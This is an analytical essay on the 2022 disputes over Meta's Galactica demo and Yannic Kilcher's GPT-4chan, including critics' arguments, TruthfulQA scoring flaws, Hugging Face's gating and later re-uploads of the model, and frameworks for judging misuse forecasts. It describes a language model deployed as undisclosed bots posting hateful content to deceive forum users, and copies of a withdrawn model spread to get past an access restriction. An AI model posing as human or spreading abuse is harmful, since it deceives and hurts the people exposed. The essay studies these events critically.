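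LeCun also compared the critics' reasoning to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other. This is a decent answer to the crushed-glass papers, since the people who requested them knew what they were asking for. Gelman still thought that if Meta had wanted people to find weaknesses, as LeCun said, those visitors had done what Meta wanted. The comparison does not answer Black's complaint that honest users of Galactica would get hurt without noticing, because people who buy a knife know that it is sharp.

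LeCun's best argument was that people had long predicted the misuse of language models and it mostly hadn't happened. The Decoder, which had reported the criticism in detail, agreed that similarly powerful models were already freely available and that no flood of AI-written fake news had appeared. Marcus therefore needed to explain why Galactica would be the tipping point when earlier models had not been.

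Galactica may have posed a greater risk than the models that were already freely available. It wrote in the format of a scientific paper, with references, and it had Meta's name behind it. It also ran in a browser, while the other models took some skill to set up, so their users' good behavior was weak evidence of what the public would do. And any fake papers that had succeeded would have gone unnoticed. LeCun's argument should have lowered everyone's confidence that a flood of fake papers was imminent, but in November 2022 it couldn't rule one out.

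LeCun was less convincing when he told Greene that it is the job of journalists and academics not to get fooled, because Greene had been talking about strangers on social media. His claim that most of the critics had never tried Galactica is hard to check, and it isn't true of several prominent ones, including Black and Greene, though Marcus's first post did rely on examples that other people had found.

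LeCun had a stronger case when he objected to how critics treated his colleagues. He said some had accused them of bad intentions or unethical behavior, and he felt he had to defend them. Ng also wanted "less vitriol toward researchers who are trying to do their best". He thought the hostility came partly from distrust of Meta, whose social networks had helped to spread disinformation. Stability AI, a smaller company, had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and received little criticism. Ng thought this difference was partly fair, since a company's record matters and a big company can put a product in front of far more people. But the difference means that the amount of criticism is a poor measure of how dangerous Galactica was.

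### Why the demo came down

Meta's official statement thanked people for their feedback and gave no reason for the pause. LeCun's tweet sounded angrier: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He told reporters that the team had been "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter", and in the comments on Gelman's blog he added that the researchers had decided to close the demo, not the public relations or marketing staff or the management of Meta's research lab.

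A year later Meta's Joelle Pineau gave VentureBeat a different reason, saying that Meta had closed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver had been too big, and Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations. She added that Meta had released the model without a guide to responsible use, which it had since learned to provide.

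Pineau's explanation and LeCun's are compatible, because a team can be upset by criticism and also accept that some of it is right. But Pineau was wrong to call the launch "low-key". Meta's website presented Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", and its most famous AI scientist was promoting it to a large audience, so visitors had good reason to expect a product.

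Meta's claim that Galactica was only research is also doubtful. A Meta spokesman told CNET in November 2022 that there were "no product plans", and both LeCun and Pineau insisted that the project had nothing to do with a product. But Taylor told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind, including the one agreed with Overleaf. Perhaps the spokesman meant only the demo, or did not know about Overleaf. Either way, critics who judged Galactica as a tool scientists might soon use were closer to the truth than Meta's public statements suggested.

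In remarks reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), Taylor said that about eight people had built Galactica, roughly a tenth of the usual number for such a model at the time. The team had anticipated the likely criticisms but "lost sight of the obvious" under the workload. They wanted to learn what scientists would ask a language model so that they could use those questions in further training. They assumed that visitors would take an unfinished model in good faith because the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination, including one in small print under every output. Journalists instead asked Galactica about things outside its field, which Taylor compared to giving away a free goal, though he conceded that "we should have known better."

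In the later interview with Lambert, Taylor described the demo as a gamble. He said the team wanted to be first, ahead of OpenAI and its far larger staff, and that a public demo was the quickest way to collect people's prompts. They knew the public might not be ready, "especially with the Meta branding". Taylor called the criticism "obviously overblown", and Lambert agreed.

Taylor does not deny that the demo wrote false and offensive articles, and he concedes that releasing it unchecked was a mistake. Those two points cover nearly all of the reports and most of what people like Ng and Conitzer wanted. Calling the criticism "overblown" makes sense as a judgment on the forecasts, which have to be checked against what happened afterwards.

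Taylor also said that he wasn't sure he could talk about why the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". He has not explained this, so the public explanations may be incomplete. LeCun's version, in which a distressed team decided to stop, is not very astonishing. Taylor may have been exaggerating, or there may have been an internal conflict that neither LeCun nor Pineau mentioned.

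The timing suggests that the outcry mattered, because nothing else visible happened between Tuesday and Thursday to change Meta's mind. But Black's thread, the most quoted warning, probably had little to do with the decision. He posted it on 17 November, and Vice reports that Meta closed the demo early that morning.

### What stayed available, and the form for Llama

After Meta took down the demo, all five versions of Galactica were still open source and free to download, according to an AI Business article updated on 21 November. Many people missed this. Ng congratulated the authors on withdrawing "the model", and Voicebot told its readers that only researchers who got in touch could have it. A year later, Pineau was still receiving "a lot of requests" for Galactica, although anyone could download it. Lambert said in his interview with Taylor that the models were "still out there" and that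 people could build their own demos with them.

If Greenhill was right that Galactica would be very useful to paper mills, closing the demo did little to solve the problem. Yet the outcry died down afterward, and the prominent critics do not seem to have campaigned to have the model's weights taken down too. One explanation is that they had never taken the fraud forecasts very seriously. A more charitable one is that they cared most about ordinary scientists and students, who would find Galactica on a web page endorsed by Meta and believe its output. That fits Black's and Bergstrom's complaints well, but not Greenhill's.

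The criticism also affected the release of Meta's next model, Llama, which researchers had to fill out a form to get. When someone asked LeCun why, he answered that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said that it would "destroy the fabric of society".

No prominent critic had said quite that, although Marcus's "epochal event" comes close. More importantly, the critics had mostly objected to Galactica's demo and its advertising, but Meta responded by restricting the weights of a different model. Pineau described the restriction as a lesson learned about managing releases, while LeCun presented it as a concession to unreasonable people. The weights soon leaked anyway, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

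LeCun has since left Meta, but he still holds the same view of such restrictions. In a 2022 comment on Gelman's blog, a writer who appears to be LeCun compared the fear of new technology to the Catholic Church's fear of the printing press. LeCun made the same comparison at a Paris trade fair in June 2026, when he criticized a US block on foreigners' access to Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos 5. Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that he called the block a medieval practice meant to keep people stupid.

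LeCun's quarrel with Marcus has softened a little. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) notes that LeCun doubts that making language models bigger will ever produce superintelligence, and Marcus has long been skeptical of these models too. When LeCun criticized his former employer in January 2026, Marcus wrote in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* that he was "basically on LeCun's side", though with "a huge technical asterisk".

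## How GPT-4chan was built, what researchers objected to, and how access was cut

Meta presented Galactica as a help to scientists, so its critics had to show that it misled them. Yannic Kilcher advertised GPT-4chan as "the most horrible model on the internet", so nobody had to show that its output was vile. People argued in June 2022 about what he had done with it, especially whether he should have tried it out on unsuspecting people and let strangers download it.

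### From GPT-J to GPT-4chan

Kilcher made GPT-4chan from two things that anyone could download for free. One was GPT-J, a general language model with 6 billion weights. The other was an archive of /pol/ that academics had published in 2020. Vee notes that they had rated its posts for toxicity and hoped to help researchers understand 4chan. In *GPT-4chan*, the model card he wrote as ykilcher, Kilcher explains that the archive runs from 2016 to 2019 and that he trained GPT-J on it once through. (A model card is a page that documents what a model is for and where it fails.)

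The Next Web reported that Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system. This let the model reply to other posts.

Kilcher got the idea after Elon Musk claimed that Twitter had far more bots than the official figure of 5%, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* The project took about three months. For an article in The Gradient, Andrey Kurenkov read the messages on Kilcher's public Discord server and found that Kilcher had first meant to write a paper about the project. The bots would have served as a kind of Turing test, which checks whether people can tell a machine's writing from a person's. He later dropped the paper and made a video.

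In the comments on *This is the worst AI ever*, the Reddit post where ykilcher announced the model, people compared its outputs. One typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants. Another typed "hello" and got a greeting in the voice of a self-described white nationalist. But a third typed "The meaning of life" and got a paragraph of ordinary encouragement about finding happiness and overcoming obstacles. Another user attributed this to GPT-J, the base model. That is probably right, because fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to produce each word but doesn't erase everything it learned before.

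On /pol/, Kilcher's first bot appeared to be somebody in the Seychelles who posted in every thread. Together the bots averaged about ten posts a minute, and users recognized them more by this pace than by their prose. After users worked out what was happening, Kilcher adjusted the bots and ran them again. 4chan eventually blocked him.

In GPT-4chan's model card, Kilcher "strongly recommended" against using the model in the real world without strict limits on its scope, impact and duration. He could argue that he had kept to such limits by running it on one board for two 24-hour periods, but he was still warning others against something very close to what he had just done.

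### Was GPT-4chan "more truthful"?

Kilcher also made the scientific-sounding claim that his model was "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. His evidence was its score on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a test made up of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave the uninformative answer "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To make the test hard, the researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right. This left 437, and they then wrote 380 more of the same kind without testing them on the model.

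The test therefore gives lower scores to models that are better at imitating people. Bigger models do better on most tests, but they usually did worse on this one. GPT-J gave true answers to 26.8% of the questions, while a similar model with about a fiftieth of the weights gave true answers to 43.6%. The smaller model did better because it had learned fewer myths and more often gave irrelevant answers, not because it had learned more facts.

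Kilcher emphasized the multiple-choice version. The model does not see a list of options and pick one. Instead, software calculates how probable the model finds each answer on the list and counts the question as correct if the true one comes out highest. Most questions have several false answers and one true one, and random guessing would get 22.6% right. These are the scores of GPT-4chan and some other models:

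| Model | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion weights | 19% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 21% |
| OPT, 175 billion | 21% |
| GPT-4chan, 6 billion | 22.5% |
| Random guessing | 22.6% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 26% |
| An Anthropic model of early 2022 | 31% |

The figure for GPT-3 comes from HyperAI's *Truthfulqa*, a collection of published results. GPT-4chan beat GPT-3 and, according to the model card, GPT-J, but it did not beat random guessing.

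The gap between GPT-4chan and GPT-3 is also small. With a score of p on n questions, the standard error, which measures how far luck in the choice of questions typically moves a score, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.225 × 0.775 / 817) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. GPT-4chan's lead over GPT-3 is about the same size and comes to roughly 12 questions. Kilcher's card claims that GPT-4chan "does significantly outperform" both older models, but its table marks a difference as significant if it is bigger than the standard errors. Researchers usually ask for about twice that.

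Even a solid lead wouldn't have meant much, because a model that scores below chance can improve by becoming more random. Suppose a model scores 20% because it prefers popular falsehoods, and further training scrambles its preferences on a fraction f of the questions. Its expected score is then

(1 − f) × 20% + f × 22.6%,

which goes up as f goes up. If training scrambles half the questions, the score rises to 21.3% although the model has learned nothing. Kurenkov thought that something like this had probably happened to GPT-4chan, and that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would have worked even better. Nobody has shown that this is the right explanation, but a score within a tenth of a point of chance fits it well.

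GPT-4chan also scored higher when it wrote its own answers. Here the trouble is the definition of truth. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it doesn't assert anything false, so a model that wrote "No comment" 817 times would get a perfect score. Irrelevant answers count as truthful too, provided that they are true. The researchers knew that this was only half of what anyone wants from an answer, so they also measured how often answers were informative:

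| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million weights | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a prompt that encourages truthful answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million | 58.0% | 8.0% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

UnifiedQA, a tiny model, nearly matches GPT-3's best result in the first column, but it gave a true and useful answer only 8% of the time. Kurenkov suspected that GPT-4chan had gained points in a similar way, by writing things unrelated to the question. He also doubted that an automatic judge could rate its answers properly. Lin and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-3 to rate answers, and its ratings matched those of human raters 90–96% of the time on the models they tested. But it was less reliable on long answers, and its training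 data had not included posts in the style of /pol/.

A researcher working on a Google DeepMind project later went through 256 of the multiple-choice test's questions and found another weakness. Test-takers could often find the right answer without knowing the subject. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. Three of its options are that it can, that miracles allow it and that Jesus did it. If either of the last two were true, the first would be true as well. Since only one option can be correct, the last two must be wrong. Another trick is to pick the odd one out. A short program the researcher wrote using both tricks got two thirds of the questions right without seeing the questions themselves.

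That is a flaw in the test, but it doesn't explain GPT-4chan's score, because the tricks require seeing all the options together and Kilcher's software scored each answer separately. TruthfulQA's creators replied that the flaw did not seem to have raised models' scores much, since nearly all models did better on a new version with only two options per question. They recommended the new version anyway. Others have since found that even in that version, simple features of an answer, such as its length or whether it begins with "no", help identify the true one.

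Vee thinks Kilcher made a "legitimate contribution to AI research" by exposing a weak test. Kilcher told critics that this had been his aim, although Kurenkov couldn't find anywhere he had presented the result that way. The contribution was fairly small, because Lin and colleagues had already reported that less capable models scored higher and that a model could score perfectly by never answering. Kilcher gave a memorable example of both but drew the wrong conclusion from it, at least on the model card.

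### What the critics accepted and what they didn't

The longest public argument took place on the model's page at Hugging Face. Kathryn Cramer (KCramer), the critic who said that OpenAI would have banned Kilcher for trying this with GPT-3, opened it on 6 June in *Decision to Post*. Cramer could understand training a model on 4chan and testing its truthfulness, but not letting it post "on its own and unfiltered".

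Cramer tried the public version four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur, and a sentence about climate change led to a conspiracy theory about the Rothschilds. Three of the four outputs were "off the rails", so Cramer estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts had been toxic. That is a reasonable guess, but four trials are far too few for a reliable estimate, because three bad results out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

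Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the most prominent of the early critics, agreed with Cramer that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". Oakden-Rayner is a doctor and AI safety researcher, and was then director of medical imaging research at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, according to the AI Incident Database. The objections that followed were to deceiving the users of /pol/, adding hateful posts to their board, and giving the model away.

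The complaint about deception was that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent. Oakden-Rayner said that no research ethics board would have approved this. University researchers normally need such approval, but Kilcher was working on his own and, as Vee points out, no board had authority over him. His defenders added that a YouTube prank isn't research. The abandoned paper slightly undercuts this defense, which is weak anyway because consent rules exist to protect the people in an experiment, and they are no better off if the experimenter is making a video. The objection doesn't depend on any later harm, because Kilcher had already deceived the users and had said so publicly.

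The complaint about hateful posts is harder to assess. Oakden-Rayner described 4chan as "heavily populated by teenagers" and worried about the known risk of radicalization there, but gave no figures. Kilcher told The Verge that bots and foul language were "completely expected on /pol/" and that the only effect had been some puzzlement about the Seychelles. He is right that visitors to the board would have met plenty of hatred without his bots. They increased the number of posts by only about a tenth for two days, though he had no good reason to add any. Kilcher had recorded the bots' exchanges with users and offered the records to researchers who contacted him. Those records were the obvious place to look for an effect on people, but the critics of June 2022 don't seem to have used them.

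Oakden-Rayner's main concern was that anyone could download GPT-4chan. Oakden-Rayner wanted access to it, and to other models that could do harm, to be controlled in a similar way to sensitive patient data in medicine. Researchers who want such data have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. For one well-known collection of hospital records, they must also pass a course in research ethics.

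This proposal would have preserved most of the model's scientific value. Kilcher's model card suggests using GPT-4chan to detect toxic text by comparing how probable a passage is under two models. In symbols, one calculates

log P(text under GPT-4chan) − log P(text under GPT-J),

and a high value means that the passage looks more like /pol/ than like ordinary writing. Researchers who want to do this need the weights, but the public does not. Kurenkov pointed to four earlier projects that had trained or used models to generate hate speech so that other programs could learn to recognize it. None of them had released a model trained to produce it.

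Kurenkov also noticed that Kilcher already required researchers to ask him for his records of the bots' conversations. He could have taken the same precaution with the model.

Critics who sound alike in a summary thus disagreed about what Kilcher had done wrong:

| Who | Training the model | Posting on /pol/ | Free download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramer | Understandable | Objected | Objected |
| Oakden-Rayner | Fine | Objected | Wanted registered access |
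| Kurenkov | Useful for research | Unethical to some extent | Wanted restricted access |
| The Algorithmic Bridge | Potentially fruitful | Defensible as a rigorous experiment | Objected |
| Liang, Reich and the signatories of their letter | Could be reasonable | Condemned | No demand |

The Algorithmic Bridge was the most lenient about the posting. It said a limited number of posts in the board's own style might have been acceptable in a properly designed study. But it saw no good reason to publish the model and "lose control of the downstream consequences".

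### Kilcher's challenge

Kilcher replied by challenging Oakden-Rayner to give "an actual, concrete instance of harm" from making the model available. The harm had to be one that people could not cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words", all of them freely available. On Twitter he said that a likely instance would be enough, and complained that he was "being elegantly ignored".

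Several people answered Kilcher. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, wrote that the bots had obviously strengthened 4chan's echo chamber and that it was "not impossible" that they had pushed somebody over the edge. He called it a "weird defense" to ask whether a language model did this more efficiently than a crude script. The researcher Anna Rogers compared the effect on mental health to passive smoking, which does its damage gradually. Jonathan Mannhart compared Kilcher to a polluter who demands to see one case of lung cancer caused by his own smoke.

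The pollution comparison answers half of the challenge well. Some harms are real but spread so thinly that nobody can trace one victim to one source, and Kilcher was asking for a traceable victim three days after he released the model. Kurenkov similarly compared Kilcher's actions to publishing a kit for making malicious software and then boasting, days later, that it had hurt nobody.

But we believe that smoke causes cancer because researchers have measured it in large numbers of people. None of Kilcher's critics had a comparable measurement for a few thousand extra insults on a board already full of them. Ring's "not impossible" is also true of nearly anything people post online. These replies show that the lack of a known victim doesn't prove the bots harmless, but not how much harm the bots did.

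They also mostly concern the bots' posting, whereas Kilcher had asked about the model download. He insisted in KCramer's thread that the bots were "not at issue" there because Hugging Face had only stored the model. One participant replied that the danger was the number of messages a person could produce automatically with a copy of the model, and that GPT-4chan differed from most models in its "exceptional tendency" to write abuse.

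Kurenkov gave the most specific answer. He noted that Kilcher had outlined how he made the model, released it, and published code for running it on a server. He argued that these first steps toward a hate-speech bot would save a lot of work for someone who could program but knew little about AI. Kilcher replied that he hadn't released the code for the bots, and that his way of posting wouldn't work on most websites because they require a login. He agreed that the effect of more information is "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here.

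Both of them were partly right. GPT-4chan was more convenient for a troll than GPT-J, which needed further training or careful prompting to write like /pol/. But GPT-J and the archive of posts were both free to download before and after the scandal. A competent person could have repeated Kilcher's work, and Kurenkov conceded that someone might use the same archive to build a bot for spreading hatred. So the release mainly helped people who were too unskilled or too lazy to train the model themselves but could still write a bot. Such people exist, but in 2022 nobody knew how many there were or how many of them wanted such a model.

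### How Hugging Face cut off access

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before he released the model. The company was working on a way to restrict access to models but hadn't finished it. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, said afterward that they "probably should have asked him to delay the release".

On 3 June, within hours of the video, Oakden-Rayner alerted Margaret Mitchell on Twitter. Mitchell, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, had joined Hugging Face after Google fired her. The company then had what its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called "a lot of internal debate" and decided to keep the model. It turned off the box on the model's page where visitors could type a prompt and read the result. Delangue also relied on the warnings in Kilcher's video and model card.

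Turning off the box can't have made much difference, because Kilcher ran his own website where anyone could try GPT-4chan. It also did nothing about the weights, which were the critics' concern.

Delangue explained the decision in KCramer's thread. He called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But he thought researchers could learn from the model, including about the darker parts of the web whose text sometimes ends up in the training data of ordinary models. He also cited the TruthfulQA result as an interesting insight into the limits of such tests. That was a poor reason to keep the file available to everyone, since people could read about the result.

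Several participants told him that if Hugging Face was about to restrict access, it should disable the model until the restriction was ready. One pointed out that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face instead hurried to put the restriction in place. On 7 June, Delangue announced on Twitter that a first version of gating was live and said that the technical team in Paris had started on it "as soon they woke up" (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

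Hugging Face soon went further and disabled access altogether. Its notice classed generating hate speech, spam, fake news and harassment as misuse of the model, but applied this to "all websites where bots are prohibited". A literal reading would therefore allow hateful bots on sites that permit bots. The notice mattered little by then, since nobody could download the model from that page.

People could still download the model elsewhere. When one user reported in the thread that the download no longer worked, another posted links to copies on two other public sites, saying they had copied the model because it should be allowed. Others shared it through file-sharing networks. Kilcher added a note to the model card saying that he had nothing to do with these copies and asking people to "please be safe". He also listed the digital fingerprints of the original files, which let downloaders check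 that a copy had not been tampered with but also made the unofficial copies more useful.

If the gate had existed on 3 June, Hugging Face could have asked the first thousand downloaders who they were and what they wanted the model for. Some would have lied, and a single honest applicant who favoured open access could still have spread the file, but there would have been some record of who had it. Without the gate, nobody knows who those downloaders were. Kurenkov wrote that the downloads were "clearly not done by academics intent on using it for research". That may well be true of most of them, but his only evidence was the number of downloads.

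Hugging Face never deleted the GPT-4chan page. Yannic Kilcher's profile on the site lists the model as last updated in August 2023, more than a year after the company cut off downloads.

Oakden-Rayner wanted Hugging Face to do more than gate access to the model. In remarks that Analytics India Magazine quoted, Oakden-Rayner called the company a "model custodian" and said it should review the ethics of the models it stored. Delangue admitted that his company, like most of the field, was "just scratching the surface" of such review. It had held an ethics review of sorts for GPT-4chan, but only after the release, and it reversed its decision within days.

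### The letter

Hugging Face blocked the model about two weeks before Percy Liang and Rob Reich published their open letter on 21 June. The letter is only a few paragraphs long, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July.

Liang and Reich began by saying that language models carry "a potential risk of significant harm" and that the field lacked shared norms for developing and deploying them. Even so, they wrote, AI researchers must condemn "clearly irresponsible practices", and Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan was one. They stressed the deception, which a field can recognize as wrong without having norms for language models. They wrote that Kilcher had used the model to "deceptively post" more than 30,000 times without identifying it as a bot.

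They granted that researchers might have good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to recognize it online. But they said Kilcher's decision to deploy the bot "does not meet any test of reasonableness". They concluded that "his actions deserve censure" and that he was undermining the responsible practice of AI science.

They didn't object to the free download, mention Hugging Face or ask anyone to remove anything. The word "release" appears once, where they describe Kilcher's excuse that it had all been a prank. People have often missed this. Vee, for example, wrote that Liang had censured "the release of GPT-4chan". Liang made the same distinction on Twitter as in the letter, saying that there were "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to train a model on toxic text, but that Kilcher's deployment had none of them.

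The letter also contains no forecast about GPT-4chan. Liang and Reich didn't predict a wave of copycat bots or name anyone the posts had hurt. They came closest to a claim about consequences when they described /pol/ as a community that had been "linked to white-supremacist violence such as the Buffalo shooting last month", in which a gunman had killed ten Black people at a supermarket. That link was relevant to whether posting more hatred on the board was a joke. But they didn't allege that the bots had contributed to any violence, and they had no evidence of it. The reference therefore made the case sound more serious without adding to the charge against Kilcher.

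Some critics of Kilcher's actions also disliked the letter. Dustin Tran, a machine-learning researcher, objected to a mass letter against one person. His worry was fair, because Kilcher had no employer or university to speak for him and faced hundreds of signatories who did. Critics had already made the main points on Twitter and in KCramer's thread, and the downloads had stopped, so the letter could do little except shame him.

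But Kilcher had supporters too. His video had drawn 143,000 views within about ten days, and his audience mostly liked it. He also seemed to enjoy the fight. He had promised viewers a second video with the model's raw output, but it was a Rickroll, a prank that sends people to a Rick Astley song. "AI Ethics people just mad I Rick rolled them," he tweeted on 7 June. Meanwhile, Oakden-Rayner was receiving transphobic and other hateful messages for having criticized him. Kilcher condemned the messages, but the pressure did not come only from his critics. No ethics board could discipline Kilcher, so public disapproval was about the only sanction available.

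Vee also questioned Liang and Reich's appeal to "the AI community". Most of the signatories worked for universities and large companies, but they were addressing thousands or even millions of hobbyists with free tools who had never agreed to follow their norms. Vee also asked whether the people who supplied the archive, the original model and the website deserved some of the censure. Liang and Reich blamed only Kilcher. That makes sense for the offense they described, because he alone decided to run the bots, while the others supplied tools and a place to store the model.

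## How to tell whether a warning about a model was right

Later events can test Michael Black's posts about Galactica, but not Percy Liang and Rob Reich's letter about GPT-4chan. Black predicted that invented science would get into real journals, which anyone can check. Liang and Reich wrote that Kilcher had behaved badly, and nothing that happened after June 2022 can change what he did. So it helps to work out what kind of claim a critic made before asking whether the critic was right.

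### Reports, forecasts and judgments of conduct

A report of a model's output is the easiest claim to check. Black said that Galactica had cited a paper that didn't exist, which anyone can check in a minute by searching for the title.

A forecast needs a date and a measure. Somebody could check "By the end of 2025, one new paper in a hundred will contain an invented reference", but not "Pandora's box is open". The critics of 2022 gave neither dates nor amounts, so anyone who checks their forecasts has to supply them, and that choice can decide the result. Black wrote that false text "will slip into real scientific submissions". If a single fake is enough, he was almost bound to be right, given how many papers people submit. If he meant enough fakes to change what scientists believe, he could easily have been wrong. His talk of an era of "deep scientific fakes" suggests he meant a lot more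 than one. The fair procedure is to settle on a reading before looking at the evidence.

People often credit a vague forecast with whatever bad thing happened next. A critic who wrote in 2022 that language models might erode trust in science can now point to any chatbot scandal as confirmation. An optimist's forecast that "it will mostly be fine" is just as hard to refute.

Whether someone acted wrongly doesn't depend on what followed. A doctor who tests a drug on patients without telling them has wronged them even if they all recover. Kilcher's defenders can still dispute that he acted wrongly, for instance by arguing that /pol/ users expect bots, but that argument concerns the situation in June 2022 rather than what happened later. Likewise, if somebody later did something terrible with GPT-4chan, that alone wouldn't prove that Kilcher had been reckless.

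### One model or all of them

A forecast can concern a particular model or language models in general. Gary Marcus's forecast of a "gigantic increase" in misinformation is hard to classify. He made it about Galactica, but his reasons (the text was easy to produce, fluent and often false) applied to every language model of the time.

When counting harm, it matters whether a warning was about one model or about language models as a class. If journals publish invented references that researchers got from ChatGPT, that supports a warning about the class, but it isn't evidence that Galactica hurt anyone or that closing its demo did any good. It may even suggest that the critics picked the wrong target. Likewise, if Galactica turned out to be harmless, Yann LeCun couldn't use that to show that fears about language models in general were unfounded.

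An intermediate claim is that one careless release encourages others. Liang and Reich came close to making it when they wrote that Kilcher was undermining responsible practice. The evidence for this claim would be later developers who followed his example, not damage done with his model.

### What the model added

Even if someone did harm with one of these models, they might have managed it without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the difference "marginal risk". It proposes that anyone who warns about a model with public weights should work through six steps:

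1. Say what the threat is, who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm already happens without such models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Show what the models add to the harm, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defenses.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper reaches different conclusions about two examples. Attackers could use language models to find security flaws in software, but they already had automated tools for this, and so did defenders. In 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models and judged the added risk low, though AI has since become far better at finding flaws. By contrast, people had made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, but open image models let someone with no skill produce them of a specific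 person, and there were already real victims.

The researchers applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They said the gaps left those studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but didn't make them wrong. If specialists writing whole papers on the subject usually leave something out, it is not surprising that people posting on Twitter did too.

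Kilcher's challenge to Lauren Oakden-Rayner was a rough version of the fourth step. The question was fair, but the answer depends on whether you compare the open download of GPT-4chan with GPT-J or with a gated release of the same model.

The harm from Galactica's demo should be compared with what students could do using other tools, and those tools changed within weeks. On 15 November 2022, a student who wanted a fake essay with references had few tools that were as easy to use. From 30 November, the same student could use ChatGPT. If Meta had left the demo up, it would have given cheats an unusual advantage for about two weeks. This makes the critics' forecasts less accurate, but it doesn't show poor judgment, because they couldn't have known it at the time.

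This way of assessing risk can miss small increases that add up. If each new model is only slightly more useful to a fraudster than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, even if the releases together make a large one.

### Whether the restriction prevented the harm

A critic whose forecast fails can reply that the warning worked, and sometimes that's true. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and the city repairs it, the bridge's survival doesn't discredit the engineer.

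Copies of Galactica and GPT-4chan stayed available after the models were withdrawn, so withdrawal is a weak explanation for why a predicted harm didn't appear. Meta may have limited misuse by casual users when it closed Galactica's demo, but a critic who predicted organized fraud can't use the closure to explain its absence, because organized groups could still have used a copy.

Misuse is also harder to detect when a model's weights are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the maker can't see what people do with such a model or trace a particular misuse back to it. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases such models itself, produced the guide with the safety organization Concordia AI. Somebody could have run GPT-4chan on a small forum for months without anyone finding out which model it was. A lack of known cases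 is therefore weaker evidence that a warning was wrong when the model can be downloaded than when it runs on its maker's computers, where the maker can keep records.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Whether a forecast came true and whether it was sensible to restrict the model are separate questions. Let p be the chance that the model causes some serious harm, L the size of that harm, r the share of it that a restriction would prevent, and C the loss the restriction causes, including the research and ordinary use it blocks. L should include only the harm the model adds to what people could do without it.

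Without a restriction, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × L × (1 − r) + C. The restriction is worth it when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

p × L × r > C.

In a made-up example, the chance of harm is 10%, so p = 0.1, with L = 100 and C = 5. If the restriction would prevent all of the harm, r = 1 and the left side is 0.1 × 100 × 1 = 10. That is more than 5, so the restriction is worth it. If people can easily get copies elsewhere and the restriction prevents only 30% of the harm, the left side is 0.1 × 100 × 0.3 = 3, which is less than 5, so the restriction is not worth it. With these values of p, L and C, the restriction breaks even if it prevents half the harm.

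The same fears can justify delaying a model's release but not taking it down afterward. Before 3 June 2022, Hugging Face could have kept GPT-4chan from nearly everyone by asking Kilcher to wait. Four days later, others had copies and r was much lower. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about powerful models with public weights, and recommend a lower threshold for concern before release because so little can be done later.

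The rule also explains why warnings shouldn't be judged by hindsight. In the example with r = 1, restricting the model is the right decision even though the harm would not have happened nine times out of ten. Someone who looked only at the outcome would call most of these correct decisions false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* mentions a similar case, the evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean in 1976–77. The disaster that officials feared did not happen, but later assessments found the evacuation justified. Officials who failed to warn people before other eruptions, such as that of Ontake in Japan in 2014, faced lasting criticism.

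In practice the inputs are guesses, and people disagree about them partly because they stand to lose different things. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* makes this point about weather agencies and the public, and it also applies to Galactica. If Meta closed the demo needlessly, a critic on Twitter lost nothing, while Meta's researchers lost months of work on a way to collect users' questions. Nobody in the argument wrote down a probability or a loss, but the same paper notes that even Britain's national weather service doesn't derive its severe weather warnings from explicit probabilities and losses.

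### How much a quiet outcome proves

Suppose one critic gave a certain harm a 10% chance and another gave it 60%, and the harm didn't happen. The first critic had given this outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 40%, so the evidence favors the first by 2.25 to 1. An observer who had trusted them equally beforehand should now think it about 69% likely that the first critic had the better estimate. That difference is meaningful, but it is far from enough to show that the second critic had poor judgment.

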